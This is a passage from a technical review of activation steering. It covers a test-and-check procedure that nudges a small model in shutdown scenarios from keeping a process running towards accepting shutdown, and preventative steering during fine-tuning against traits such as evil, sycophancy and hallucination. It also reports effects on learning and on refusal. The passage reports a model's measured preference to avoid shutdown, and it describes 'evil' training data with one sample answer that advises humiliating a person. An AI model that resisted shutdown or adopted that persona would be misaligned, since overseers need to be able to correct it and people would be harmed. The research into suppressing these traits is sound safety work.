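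Written instructions also worked about as well as capping, much as Yang and colleagues found for prompting. Meek and colleagues expect instructions to become less reliable in very long tasks, where the model may lose track of them.

A normal range also depends on the kind of text. The projections shifted when the researchers moved from programming to questions in ordinary language, so the researchers had to set aside 91 of 400 examples to choose new limits. Neither capping study includes a comparison with CAST in its main results.

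### Trying several strengths and checking the answer

All of these methods calculate an edit and apply it without checking that it works. In a study from September 2026, Davaripour instead tried edits of increasing size and kept the smallest one that passed a set of checks. Davaripour gave Qwen3.5-0.8B short scenarios about a shutdown and had it choose between two answers, labelled A and B. One answer accepted the shutdown (STOP) and the other left the process running (KEEP).

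The steering direction came from a gradient, which shows how a small change in each number of the activation would affect the model's preference for KEEP over STOP. Davaripour averaged the gradients over 24 training scenarios and rescaled the result to length one. Steering then works in three stages:

1. A classifier reads activations from three layers and estimates whether the prompt concerns a shutdown. If the estimate is below 0.45, the model answers without steering.
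2. If the model already prefers STOP, its answer stands.
3. If it prefers KEEP, the procedure tries edits equal to 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the activation's length, in that order. It accepts the first one that changes the answer to STOP and lowers the probability of KEEP. The combined probability of A and B must also stay above 0.5 and fall by no more than 0.02, which rules out edits that merely push the model towards nonsense. If every edit fails, the original answer stands.

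Davaripour chose this procedure from 160 candidates using the training data, then tested it on 192 new scenarios. Half involved a shutdown and half were unrelated control tasks. Davaripour ran each scenario twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time.

The classifier detected 72 of the 96 shutdown scenarios. In 84 of the resulting tests, the model preferred KEEP before steering, and steering changed 2 of those answers. The share of STOP answers across all shutdown tests rose from 39.6% to 40.6%. Steering also changed two answers in a separate validation set. Three of the four changes required the largest permitted edit, so a higher maximum might have changed more answers, at the risk of more side effects.

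None of the answers to the control tasks changed, although the classifier wrongly flagged 8 of the 96 control scenarios. This is limited evidence of safety because only the 16 tests from those eight scenarios got past the classifier. Control tasks also have no KEEP or STOP answer, so the rule for accepting an edit may have been impossible to satisfy. The study didn't measure general capability or compare the procedure with CAST.

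Experiments on a model this small can show that the procedure runs and that a second check can block edits after a false trigger. They are also quick, and this evaluation took about a minute on one older graphics card. They can't show much about shutdown resistance in capable AI agents. The model only picked a letter, and in all four successful cases it had already chosen STOP when the answers appeared in the opposite order. Steering may therefore have corrected a preference for one position or letter rather than a stable preference for staying on.

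The procedure also had up to five chances to change each answer. Davaripour notes that separating the effect of the direction from that of repeated attempts would require a baseline with the same number of tries. One option would be a random direction tested at the same five strengths. Longer answers would be harder still, because checking the next token gives little information about the quality of the text that follows.

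## Steering during fine-tuning and why it works

The methods described so far all edit activations while people use the model, so they need a gate or a limit to protect responses that the edit could harm. Preventative steering adds the vector for an unwanted trait only during fine-tuning. The finished model runs without any edit, so it needs no gate that could misfire, although the training may still have changed other behaviours (see the next section).

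Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025). *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of why it works. Its main case is fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,681 conversations that make it "evil". In one, a user asks how to help someone become more open to different perspectives, and the answer recommends isolating and humiliating that person.

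### The procedure

1. Build the trait vector by subtraction, as in the first section. Grant and colleagues contrast the model's answers under a prompt that asks for the trait with its answers under a neutral one (or, for some traits, one that asks for the opposite). Another language model scores both answers for the trait from 0 to 100, and the researchers keep a pair only if the first answer scores at least 50 and the second scores less.
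2. Add the vector during training. Whenever the model processes a training example, the code replaces h with h + αv at one layer, for every token. For the evil data, this was layer 20 of 28, with a coefficient of 2.
3. Fine-tune as usual. The researchers trained a low-rank adapter of rank 64 and kept the vector fixed. Three passes through the data took about 15 minutes on one H100 graphics card.
4. Remove the vector.
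5. Test the model without it. The model answers 20 questions that invite the trait, ten times each, and the average score is its trait expression. A second model, trained on the same data without the vector, shows how much of the trait the data would otherwise have taught.

Other researchers follow the same steps with different settings. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) steers Qwen2.5-7B at layer 20 for sycophancy and layer 16 for hallucination, with coefficients from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) compares coefficients of 1 and 5 and keeps 5, which worked better. Coefficients are hard to compare across papers because the size of the edit also depends on the length of v.

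Some experiments add a vector at every layer instead of just one. In one such experiment, Grant and colleagues used vectors built from the effect of evil prompts on the model's activations, and trait expression ended at 13.0. But an edit at an early layer carries through to later ones, so adding the full vector at each layer can make the total edit much larger than intended.

Building the vector can fail if the model refuses to show the trait. None of the 1,000 answers that Qwen3-4B gave under the evil prompts counted as evil, and nearly all were refusals. The resulting vector pointed from normal answers to refusals, and training with it gave no protection. The researchers solved this by feeding Qwen3-4B evil answers written by a larger Qwen model and building the vector from Qwen3-4B's activations on that text.

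On Qwen2.5-7B, training on the evil data without protection raised trait expression from 0 to 91.7. Adding the vector reduced this, and larger coefficients reduced it further:

| Coefficient during training | Trait expression afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91.7 |
| 1 | 63.3 |
| 1.5 | 44.5 |
| 2 | 33.3 |
| 9 | 2.8 |

These scores depend on which language model judges the answers, and the judge used here was more lenient than the others the researchers tried. Comparisons between models are more reliable than the scores themselves. When a second judge rescored 192,000 answers, it didn't significantly reverse any of the 5,005 significant differences between models that the researchers checked.

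### Why adding a trait reduces how much the model learns of it

The usual explanation, as Tang and colleagues put it, is that the vector already supplies the trait, so training never needs to write it into the weights. The two-dimensional example from the first section can show how this might work. Let the direction u now stand for evil, and suppose that the model's ordinary answers have a component of 2 along it, while the answers in the training data call for a component of 7. The vector v has a length of 5. If a is the component that the weights produce, the model's error is 7 − a − 5α, and the loss that training tries to reduce can be half the square of that error:

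L = ½(7 − a − 5α)²

Training changes a until the error disappears, and then the developer removes the vector. The table shows what happens when a starts at 2:

| Coefficient | Component with the vector, before training | Push from training | Loss before training | Component after training, vector removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | +5 | 12.5 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | +2.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
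| 2 | 12 | −5 | 12.5 | −3 |

Without the steering vector, the weights have to learn the whole trait. With a coefficient of 1, the vector supplies as much of the trait as the training data contain, so the weights don't need to learn it. With a coefficient of 2, the vector supplies too much, so training pushes the weights the other way, and the model is less evil once the vector is removed than it was before training.

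In this example, the final component is 7 − 5α whatever the starting value of a. Preventative steering should therefore also reduce a trait the model already has, and it did in experiments by Grant and colleagues. They first trained a model to be evil, with a trait expression of 91.7, and then trained it on the same evil data again. Without the vector, trait expression was 91.4 after the second round. With the vector, it was 61.0 points lower at a coefficient of 2 and 88.4 points lower at 9. At every coefficient they tested on both models, this reduction was within 2.8 points of the reduction the vector produced in a model that had never been evil.

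A similar argument works for the probabilities of whole answers. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, apply it to preference training, in which a model learns to give answers that people or another model rated higher. If training maximises the reward while penalising large departures from the original model, and the reward combines independent scores c₁, c₂ and so on for different concepts, the best possible result is:

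log P_new(answer) = log P_old(answer) + (1/β)(log c₁ + log c₂ + …) + constant

Here β sets the size of the penalty. One of the scores may reward something unintended, such as flattery. Steering towards flattery during training makes flattering answers more likely, so the steered model already accounts for that score and training does not push the weights towards flattery.

Suppose half the answers in a dataset are sycophantic, but the model gives such answers only 10% of the time. To match the data, training has to raise the odds of a sycophantic answer from 1:9 to 1:1, a factor of 9. If a steering vector applied during training multiplies the odds by 3, training only has to raise them by another factor of 3. If the vector multiplies them by 27, training has to cut them to a third. Assuming the vector has the same effect on the odds throughout, removing it then leaves odds of 1:27, which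 is lower than before training.

Bhalla and colleagues tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B by altering 5% of its training data to teach it traits such as overconfidence. Steering toward these traits during preference training substantially reduced most of them, though by varying amounts. Conversely, steering against a trait that developers want, such as playfulness, makes the model learn more of it.

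A competing explanation is that the model learns to be evil only when the vector is present, and behaves well afterwards because that cue is gone. If this fully explained the effect, any vector should work equally well. But a sycophancy vector with a coefficient of 5 left evil expression at 81.4, and random vectors were also much less effective than the evil vector.

Cues seem to matter to some extent. The main tests used the same system prompt as training. When Grant and colleagues changed it, the protected model's evil expression dropped from 33.3 to 4.8, while the unprotected model's fell by only 6.7 points. Some of the evil behaviour the protected model had learned therefore depended on the training prompt. Testing only with a new system prompt could overstate the protection.

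### Measuring the training signal

In real models, the counterpart to the push from training in the two-dimensional example is the negative gradient of the loss with respect to an activation. This is the direction in which training would move the activation to lower the loss if it could change the activation directly.

Grant and colleagues compare this direction with the trait vector:

C = average over tokens of cos(−∇L, v)

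A positive C means that training pushes activations towards the trait, which the researchers call an amplifying signal. A negative C means an attenuating signal, which pushes them away from it. (An early version of the paper left out the minus sign, so its positive and negative values have the opposite meaning.)

Before any fine-tuning, the researchers ran the model on 200 of the evil conversations and averaged C over the response tokens. At layer 20, C was 0.0122 without the vector. Adding the vector with a coefficient of 2 changed it to −0.0214, which means the data now pushed the model away from evil instead of towards it.

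Both numbers are small and correspond to angles of 89.3 and 91.2 degrees. This makes sense because most of what the model can learn from a sentence has nothing to do with evil. But even a small push can add up if it points the same way over thousands of examples.

A random vector also produces a push against its own direction. This helps little, because the evil data weren't pushing the model along that direction and the signal along the evil vector hardly changes.

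The signal also changed during training much as the two-dimensional example would suggest:

| Model in training | How the signal is measured | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | Without the vector | 0.0122 | −0.0041 |
| Protected | With the vector | −0.0226 | −0.0040 |
| Protected | Without the vector | 0.0122 | 0.0308 |

(These measurements use 100 conversations instead of 200, so the starting value with the vector differs slightly from the one above.)

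The push towards evil disappeared as the unprotected model learned the trait, while the push away from evil in the protected model faded as its weights compensated for the vector. Without the vector, the protected model fitted the evil data less well along this direction than it had before training, so the push towards evil had grown. This could matter if someone later fine-tunes the protected model on similar data without the vector, but we can't tell from a stronger push on a fixed set of examples how quickly the model would learn the trait.

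The activations also moved in the expected directions. After training, the unprotected model's average component along the evil vector was 5.7 higher than the original model's, while the protected model's was 7.0 lower, even with no vector present.

One complication is that training changes weights, and these affect the activations of many tokens at once. If J_t describes how the activation of token t responds to small changes in the weights, one small training step changes that activation by approximately

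Δh_t = −η Σ_s J_t J_sᵀ ∇_s L

where η is the size of the step and the sum covers every token s in the text. The change therefore mixes the gradients of all the tokens and needn't point along the negative gradient of token t. To check whether this matters, Grant and colleagues made a single training step on each of 100 conversations and measured how the activations actually moved. Having the vector present during the step turned the movement away from evil in 88% of conversations at layer 16, and in all of them at layers 20 and 24. The gradient was therefore a reasonable guide to the direction of change, at least for one step.

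### Forcing the signal in one direction

So far, the change in signal could be a by-product of whatever really protects the model. Grant and colleagues tested this by altering the gradient directly during training. They did this at the output of all 28 layers and for every token. If g is the negative gradient and u is the trait vector rescaled to length one, the component of g along the trait is s = g·u. They changed it in three ways:

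- To force attenuation, they reversed the component whenever s was positive.
- To force amplification, they reversed it whenever s was negative.
- To neutralise it, they set the component to zero.

For example, if g = (2, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), then the component of g along u is s = 2. Forced attenuation changes this component to −2, which gives (−0.4, −2.2). Neutralising removes the component, which gives (0.8, −0.6). Forced amplification leaves g unchanged.

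The table shows trait expression after one pass through the training data. In the first three rows, the researchers added no vector to the activations:

| Training | Direction of the forced signal | Unaltered | Attenuated | Amplified | Neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil data | Evil | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| Evil data | Random | 90.0 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 90.2 |
| Normal data | Evil | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.7 | 0.0 |
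| Evil data with preventative steering | Evil | 23.6 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 43.2 |

Forcing the gradient signal away from evil prevented the model from learning the trait, even though every training example still taught it. When the signal was forced towards evil, the model became evil even if it was trained on harmless data. The same changes along a random direction had almost no effect, so the results don't come from changing gradients in general. Forcing the signal towards evil also overrode preventative steering, raising trait expression from 23.6 to 91.5.

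Forced attenuation lowered the coherence score of the model's answers only from 89.4 to 81.8, but forced amplification cut it to 31.0 on the evil data and 47.5 on the normal data. The figure of 97.7 therefore comes from a badly damaged model.

The simple explanation fits the last column less well. In the two-dimensional example, removing the push along u would leave a at 2, and the model would learn nothing. But the real model reached 89.6, almost as high as without any change. It must have learned to be evil through other directions, which is plausible because a difference in means gives only one direction and an evil answer differs from a normal one in many ways.

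Neutralising the component also weakened preventative steering but didn't eliminate its effect. With the component intact, the vector lowered trait expression by 66.4 points, from 90.0 to 23.6. With the component neutralised, the vector lowered it by 46.4 points, from 89.6 to 43.2. About 70% of the protection therefore didn't depend on the part of the gradient that the researchers had measured. This is less surprising given how broadly the vector alters the gradient. Grant and colleagues' figures imply that less than 8% of the change (measured by squared magnitude) can lie along the evil vector, and nobody has worked out what the rest does.

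The researchers stopped after one pass because forcing attenuation for longer made the model incoherent. With three passes, the training loss fell at first and then rose to 7.61, and the average component of the model's activations along the evil vector went from about −23 to −860. The model's trait expression was 0, but only because it produced strings of unrelated words instead of sentences.

Ordinary preventative steering avoids this collapse because the push weakens as the weights adjust. With a coefficient of 2, the component moved to about −30 and stayed there. Under forced attenuation, the component can't settle because the method reverses every push that would bring the activations back. Preventative steering causes the same collapse if the vector is large enough. With a coefficient of 100, the component reached −862 and coherence fell to 0.

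The forcing experiment is good evidence that the direction of the signal affects whether a model learns a trait. It doesn't show how much of the benefit of preventative steering comes from that signal, because forcing is much more extreme than the vector's effect. The experiment also covers only one trait on one model.

### Does the vector explain the trait away?

If the vector simply supplied the trait, the steered model should assign higher probability to the evil training answers, and so have a lower loss on them. The loss is the average of −ln p over the tokens in the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

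Grant and colleagues measured the loss on the evil answers before training. Without the vector, the loss was 3.703. Adding the vector with a small coefficient reduced the loss slightly, and it was lowest at a coefficient of 0.75. Coefficients above 1 raised it above 3.703. At the main setting of 2, the loss was 3.968, so the steered model predicted the evil answers less well than the unsteered model. A random vector of the same length raised the loss almost as much, to 3.938.

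Protection kept improving over the same range. At a coefficient of 1, where the vector still lowered the loss, the trained model had a trait expression of 63.3. At 2, it had fallen to 33.3, and at 9 to 2.8. A lower loss therefore isn't necessary for protection. (It may be closer to the truth for inoculation prompting, a related method that adds a prompt instead of a vector and did lower the loss, to 3.358.)

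The loss and the training signal are closely connected, and the chain rule shows how. With steering at one layer, the activation of each token t becomes

h'_t = h_t + αv

The layers below the edit produce h_t, so it doesn't depend on α. When α increases by a small amount, every h'_t therefore moves along v by that amount times v. The loss changes by the sum of the effects on all the tokens:

dL/dα = Σ_t (∇_t L · v)

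If the loss falls as α grows, the sum is negative and the negative gradient points along v overall, which is an amplifying signal. If the loss rises, the signal is attenuating. At the coefficient where the loss is lowest, the sum is zero and the signal switches from amplifying to attenuating. In the two-dimensional example, the sum is −25 at α = 0, 0 at α = 1 and 25 at α = 2.

Once α is past the point of lowest loss, the vector adds more of the trait than fits the training data. A loss that rises with α is then equivalent to training pushing the model away from the trait.

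C approximates the sum because it gives every token equal weight, however large its gradient, and leaves out the prompt. The approximation was good in practice. On the evil data, C changed sign between coefficients of 0.5 and 0.75, and the loss was lowest at 0.75. Across 44 combinations of vector, dataset and prompt, the sign changed within 0.41 of the coefficient with the lowest loss, and usually within 0.2.

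The idea of explaining the trait away therefore describes small coefficients reasonably well, but strong protection requires larger ones. In the odds example, this is the case where the vector multiplies the odds by 27 and training has to bring them back down. Bhalla and colleagues' formula allows for this overshoot, but the usual short explanation omits it.

Even at small coefficients, the explanation is incomplete. The two-dimensional example predicts that the model learns none of the trait at the coefficient where the loss is lowest. The real model still had a trait expression of 63.3 at a coefficient of 1, which is already past that point. This is probably because the model can learn the trait along directions that the vector doesn't cover, as with the neutralised gradient.

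### Screening a vector before training

Developers can compute C without training the model, so they can use it to check a candidate vector before fine-tuning. They run the original model on a few hundred training examples, with and without the vector, and see whether the vector changes the signal from amplifying to attenuating.

Grant and colleagues tested this with vectors for evil and sycophancy, using each on the data for both traits. At a coefficient of 5, the evil vector produced a strongly attenuating signal along both traits, with C at −0.037 or lower at some layers. The sycophancy vector did so only along sycophancy, where C reached about −0.044. Along the evil vector, the signal at layer 20 was still amplifying, at 0.007. These measurements suggested that the evil vector would protect against both traits and the sycophancy vector only against sycophancy.

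Training gave broadly the same answer:

| Training data | Vector | Coefficient | Trait expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | None | 0 | 91.7 |
| Evil | Evil | 1.5 | 44.5 |
| Evil | Sycophancy | 1.5 | 87.1 |
| Evil | Sycophancy | 5 | 81.4 |
| Sycophantic | None | 0 | 94.1 |
| Sycophantic | Sycophancy | 1.5 | 56.2 |
| Sycophantic | Evil | 1.5 | 80.6 |
| Sycophantic | Evil | 5 | 59.2 |

The evil vector needed a coefficient of 5 to protect against sycophancy about as well as the sycophancy vector did at 1.5. The two vectors have similar lengths at layer 20, so a difference in length doesn't explain the asymmetry. Comparing the vectors couldn't have predicted it either, because the angle between them is the same in either order. C can differ because it also depends on the training data.

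The screen did less well when the researchers tried more traits. They chose some of the coefficients below with a calibration test that the next section describes, and the scores for evil come from a repeat run:

| Trait | Coefficient | C without the vector | C with the vector | Unprotected expression | Protected expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 2 | 0.0122 | −0.0214 | 91.6 | 32.8 |
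| Talking like a pirate | 2 | 0.0233 | −0.0517 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
| Sycophancy | 2 | −0.0013 | −0.0233 | 94.2 | 37.1 |
| Answering in Spanish | 2 | 0.0011 | 0.0015 | 79.2 | 0.0 |
| Hallucination | 9 | 0.0090 | −0.0436 | 99.3 | 86.0 |

Hallucination is the most worrying case because the screen passes a vector that barely works. The signal changed more for hallucination than for evil, but trait expression fell by only 13 points. Tang and colleagues also found hallucination hard to prevent. With a coefficient of 3, hallucination stayed at 77% on Qwen2.5-7B, 95% on Llama-3.1-8B and 70% on Qwen2.5-14B. Sycophancy varied more across the same models, at 60%, 28% and 76%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

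Hallucination may be so resistant because invented facts differ from one answer to the next, so a model can learn to produce them in many ways that a single vector doesn't cover. Neither group tested this explanation.

The opposite mistake happened with Spanish. C stayed slightly positive, so a strict screen would have rejected a vector that blocked the habit completely. The chain rule explains this result, because the vector raised the loss steeply but the curve happened to flatten near a coefficient of 2. On either side, C was −0.0923 at a coefficient of 1.5 and −0.0534 at 3, which clearly indicates attenuation. Measuring C at several coefficients would have prevented the mistake.

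Before the researchers added the vector, the training signal for sycophancy was very slightly attenuating. The model still learned sycophancy when trained without the vector, and adding the vector reduced it. So the signal doesn't have to be amplifying at the start for the model to learn a trait or for the vector to reduce it.

Sometimes, though, its absence is a useful warning. On Qwen3-4B, the signal for hallucination was already strongly attenuating without the vector, at −0.14, and the vector then failed almost completely, lowering trait expression only from 99.2 to 98.5. For pirate speech on the same model, the signal changed from 0.19 to −0.14 and trait expression fell from 95.2 to 2.5. (The researchers averaged the gradients before taking the cosine here, so these values are much larger than those in the table and only the signs are comparable.)

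The size of the change is a poor predictor of how well a vector will work. On Llama-3.1-8B, the evil vector shifted C by −0.068, about twice as much as on Qwen2.5-7B, but trait expression ended higher, at 55.8 compared with 32.8 on Qwen2.5-7B.

A developer choosing between many vectors, layers and coefficients can therefore use C to decide which ones to train first. If the signal still amplifies at every coefficient, the vector is probably not worth a full run. A vector that passes this screen still needs a trial run, especially if the target is hallucination. The screen saves little time for a 7-billion-parameter model that trains in 15 minutes. It would be more useful for much larger models, but the largest model Grant and colleagues tested it on has 14 billion parameters.

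## What steering during fine-tuning costs

Preventative steering adds very little computation to training, and the finished model runs at its normal speed. The main drawback is that a vector that blocks an unwanted trait may also block something the developer wanted to teach, or unintentionally change other behaviours. These side effects are harder to undo than those of always-on steering. A developer can weaken always-on steering at any time, but must retrain the model to change the coefficient of preventative steering.

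### Teaching a model new facts

Chen and Arditi, two of the researchers who introduced preventative steering, tested it while teaching a model new facts, a task in which the wanted and unwanted effects of training are closely linked. The model can fit the training data by learning the facts or by becoming more willing to state things it has no basis for, so the training can make it hallucinate more.

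They collected 1,000 facts about events after the training cutoff of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and turned each one into 20 differently worded question-and-answer conversations. After fine-tuning, they asked the model about each fact in new words. They also measured hallucination with the trait test from the previous section.

The original model had a hallucination score of about 20 and already answered about 6% of the new questions correctly, because it could guess some facts from earlier events. Chen and Arditi brought the score back to about 20 either by fine-tuning normally and then subtracting the hallucination vector on every input, or by using preventative steering. They edited every layer in both cases.

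| Training and steering | Coefficient | Correct answers on new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | none | 93% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, then always-on steering | 2.0 | 37% |
| Preventative steering | 1.25 | 79% |

Both methods had the same effect on hallucination, so the comparison is fair in the sense described earlier. Preventative steering kept 73 of the 87 points that ordinary training had added, while always-on steering kept 31. Always-on steering also lowered MMLU accuracy substantially, whereas preventative steering preserved it at every coefficient tested.

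With preventative steering, the model still learned about 140 fewer of the 1,000 facts than it did without steering, and this loss did not show up in its MMLU score. MMLU mostly tests knowledge the model had before fine-tuning, so it doesn't measure whether the model learned what the new data were meant to teach.

The two methods probably lose facts for a similar reason. A vector that steers the model away from making things up may also steer it away from stating anything unfamiliar, and recently learned facts are among the least familiar things the model knows. Always-on steering leaves the weights unchanged, so switching it off brings the facts back. Preventative steering acts during training, so its effect is in the weights and can't be switched off afterward. Chen and Arditi didn't include conditional steering in this comparison, so we don't know whether it would have preserved more of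 the facts.

### Training on data that doesn't teach the trait

Developers often don't know whether a dataset teaches an unwanted trait, so they might add the vector as a precaution. Chen and Arditi tried this on the same model with two harmless datasets. One contained correct medical answers, and the other contained answers the model had generated itself. Training on its own answers should not change the model, so any change in its traits should come from the vector.

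Neither dataset made the model evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. With preventative steering, the evil score stayed near zero, while sycophancy and hallucination fell from their original levels to about zero. MMLU accuracy hardly changed.

This is the same overshoot as in the previous section. Fitting harmless data requires no more of the trait than the model already has, so training compensates for whatever the vector adds by pushing the trait below its original level.

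Preventative steering can reduce hallucination, which is usually welcome, but it can also reduce traits that developers want to keep. When Grant and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on optimistic answers, its optimism score rose from 77.7 to 88.7 without steering but fell to 67.5 with preventative steering.

In a preliminary trial, Chen and Arditi tested whether steering with the evil vector during training interferes with learning medicine. They trained on correct medical answers with a steering coefficient of 3, which was enough to eliminate the evil trait when they trained on a version of the answers that contained mistakes. The rate of medical mistakes fell from 12% to 4% with or without the vector. MMLU accuracy was 72.3% with the vector and 68.8% without it, compared with 72.4% for the original model.

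Preventative steering seems to have had no downside in this trial. But this was an easier test than teaching new facts while trying to prevent hallucination, because giving correct medical advice has little to do with being evil.

### A harmless habit in the same data

Grant and colleagues tested more directly whether preventative steering blocks wanted learning. They converted every answer in the evil training data to capital letters, so a model trained on it could learn both a harmful trait and a harmless habit. A perfectly selective method would produce a model that wrote in capitals but wasn't evil. They measured the habit as the share of letters in capitals, which doesn't require a judge model.

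Without steering, the trained model wrote 99.4% of its letters in capitals and had an evil score of 91.9. A coefficient of 2 cut the evil score to 37.5, but it also cut the share of capitals to 50.8%. The next table gives the results for a second set of questions:

| Coefficient | Evil score | Letters in capitals | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2 | 98.5% | 80.3 |
| 0.5 | 81.9 | 99.2% | 79.8 |
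| 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% | 79.1 |
| 1.5 | 45.7 | 80.5% | 78.7 |
| 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% | 82.6 |
| 2.5 | 21.6 | 21.7% | 85.6 |
| 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% | 86.8 |
| 6 | 4.3 | 4.1% | 90.5 |
| 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% | 89.3 |

Light steering reduced the evil trait with little effect on the harmless capitals habit. Raising the coefficient from 0 to 1 lowered the evil score by 32 points and the capitals score by only 2. Stronger steering suppressed the harmless habit much more. Raising the coefficient from 2 to 2.5 lowered the evil score by another 11 points but the capitals score by 36. At 6, both the trait and the habit had almost disappeared.

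Coherence rose at the higher coefficients, so a developer who tracked only the evil score and coherence would have seen only improvement. MMLU wouldn't have helped either, because a model can pick the right answer whether or not it has learned to write in capitals.

It is unclear why a vector for evil should block capital letters. The model may partly tie what it learns to the vector's presence, so that both the evil and the capitals weaken when the developer removes the vector. The earlier finding that a new system prompt made the protected model much less evil suggests that such ties exist, but it doesn't show that they explain the loss of capitals.

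The test is also harsh because every training answer was both evil and in capitals. In a real dataset, many examples would usually show the wanted lesson without the unwanted trait, which might make the two easier to separate.

The cost also varies a lot between models. Grant and colleagues repeated the test and, for each model and trait, picked the coefficient whose effect on capitals came closest to that of another defence. These are therefore not the best possible settings:

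| Model and trait | Coefficient | Trait score, without and with steering | Capitals, without and with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | 2 | 98.0 → 38.9 | 99% → 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination | 9 | 99.8 → 96.0 | 99% → 65% |
| Qwen3-4B, evil | 2 | 91.1 → 42.0 | 100% → 98% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, evil | 3 | 94.1 → 67.6 | 100% → 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, evil | 6 | 93.4 → 49.1 | 100% → 97% |

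On Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, preventative steering roughly halved the evil score and left the harmless habit of using capitals almost intact, so the heavy loss of capitals on Qwen2.5-7B is not a general effect of the method. The worst trade-off was for hallucination, where the model lost a third of its capitals while the trait fell by only 4 points.

Steering also varied in how selectively it blocked style traits. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained to talk like a pirate and write in capitals, a vector for pirate speech blocked both traits. But when the model was trained to answer in Spanish and in capitals, a vector for capitals with a coefficient of 1 blocked only the capitals and left the Spanish, with a score of 95.1.

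An independent comparison also found that preventative steering can block wanted learning. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) studied models that become broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad answers. For example, a model trained on one such dataset to write code with hidden security flaws may then give dangerous advice on everyday questions. Adding an evil vector during training was very effective against this spread, and the answers stayed coherent.

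However, the vector made the models learn less of the narrow behaviour in the data. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a drawback because they wanted a defence that a company could apply to its customers' training runs without stopping the customers from teaching models their own tasks.

The method did worst with reinforcement learning, where a model produces its own answers and training rewards the good ones. There, adding the evil vector could stop the model from learning its task at all, probably because the vector changes the model's answers and few of the changed answers earn a reward to learn from. In ordinary fine-tuning, the vector can't change the answers because the dataset fixes them in advance.

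### The effect on harmful requests

Chen and Arditi's experiments suggested that preventative steering doesn't harm general knowledge, but didn't test whether it changes which requests a model refuses. Tang and colleagues tested this in a later audit. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B to be sycophantic or to hallucinate, with one sweep of steering coefficients from 0 to 3 for each combination of model and trait. They measured MMLU, coherence, the trait itself and, on three benchmarks, compliance with harmful requests.

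MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points within any of the six sweeps, and coherence stayed level or rose slightly. The attack success rate on HarmBench changed far more when the researchers steered with the hallucination vector:

| Model | Attack success, coefficient 0 | Attack success, coefficient 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% |

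The vector changed refusal much more than hallucination, which stayed at 70% or above on all three models. Most of the change in refusal happened at coefficients up to 1.25, where hallucination was still above 96%. So a developer who raised the coefficient until hallucination started to fall would already have changed how the model responds to harmful requests.

Tang and colleagues suggest that steering may have reduced successful attacks partly by preventing fine-tuning from weakening refusal. Without steering, the models trained to hallucinate complied with far more harmful requests than those trained to be sycophantic (61% against 8% on Llama, for example), so training on invented facts seems to have weakened refusal. The paper doesn't report attack success for the original models, so we can't tell whether steering preserved their normal level of refusal or raised it.

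The audit also does not show whether the models became too cautious, because it used only the unsafe prompts from XSTest and left out the safe ones that sound dangerous. A model that refused more requests of every kind would also have a lower attack success rate.

Even on unsafe prompts, XSTest results were less favourable than HarmBench results. With the hallucination vector, compliance with these XSTest prompts levelled off at about 25–30% for the smaller Qwen model and 37–43% for the larger one, while both models' HarmBench scores fell close to zero.

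Steering with the sycophancy vector produced smaller changes, and the benchmarks disagreed about their direction:

- On Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench attack success rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, but compliance with XSTest's unsafe prompts fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%.
- On Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench fell from 20% to 14% and StrongREJECT from 17% to 5%, while XSTest compliance rose slightly.
- On Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench ended where it began, at 48%. StrongREJECT fell from 67% to 61%, but XSTest compliance rose from 42% to 59%.

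Some of these disagreements may be noise. The HarmBench percentages reported to one decimal place all fit a test of 159 prompts. If the test was that size, successful attacks on Llama rose from 13 to 19. The fall on XSTest was about 4 prompts out of 200. The rise there from 42% to 59% on the larger Qwen model was about 34 prompts, which is harder to dismiss as noise. A developer who tested that model only with HarmBench would have missed this rise.

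### Why the results on hallucination differ

Chen and Arditi brought hallucination back to its original level with a coefficient of 1.25. Tang and colleagues could not get it below 70% with a coefficient of 3, and Grant and colleagues still measured a score of 86.0 with a coefficient of 9. The studies differ in at least three ways.

The most important difference is probably the training data. In the new-facts experiment, the answers were meant to be true and hallucination was a by-product, so the model could fit the data perfectly without becoming more prone to making things up. In the other two studies, the training answers were full of invented facts. A model can't learn to reproduce those answers without learning to hallucinate, so the vector had to counteract the main behavior the data taught.

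Chen and Arditi added a vector at every layer, while the other two groups used a single layer. Steering every layer may cover more of the ways a model can learn to invent facts. Because of this difference, the coefficients aren't comparable, so 1.25 at every layer isn't necessarily a weaker edit than 3 or 9 at one layer.

Differences in scoring probably matter least. All three groups used versions of the same procedure, and the original Qwen2.5-7B scored about 20 for hallucination in both Chen and Arditi's and Grant and colleagues' experiments, so their scales seem to agree. When Grant and colleagues had a different model rescore 7,200 answers from their hallucination experiments, the average scores moved by only a few points, far too little to explain the gap between 20 and 86. These scores are average ratings, not shares of false statements, even where a paper prints them with a percent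 sign.

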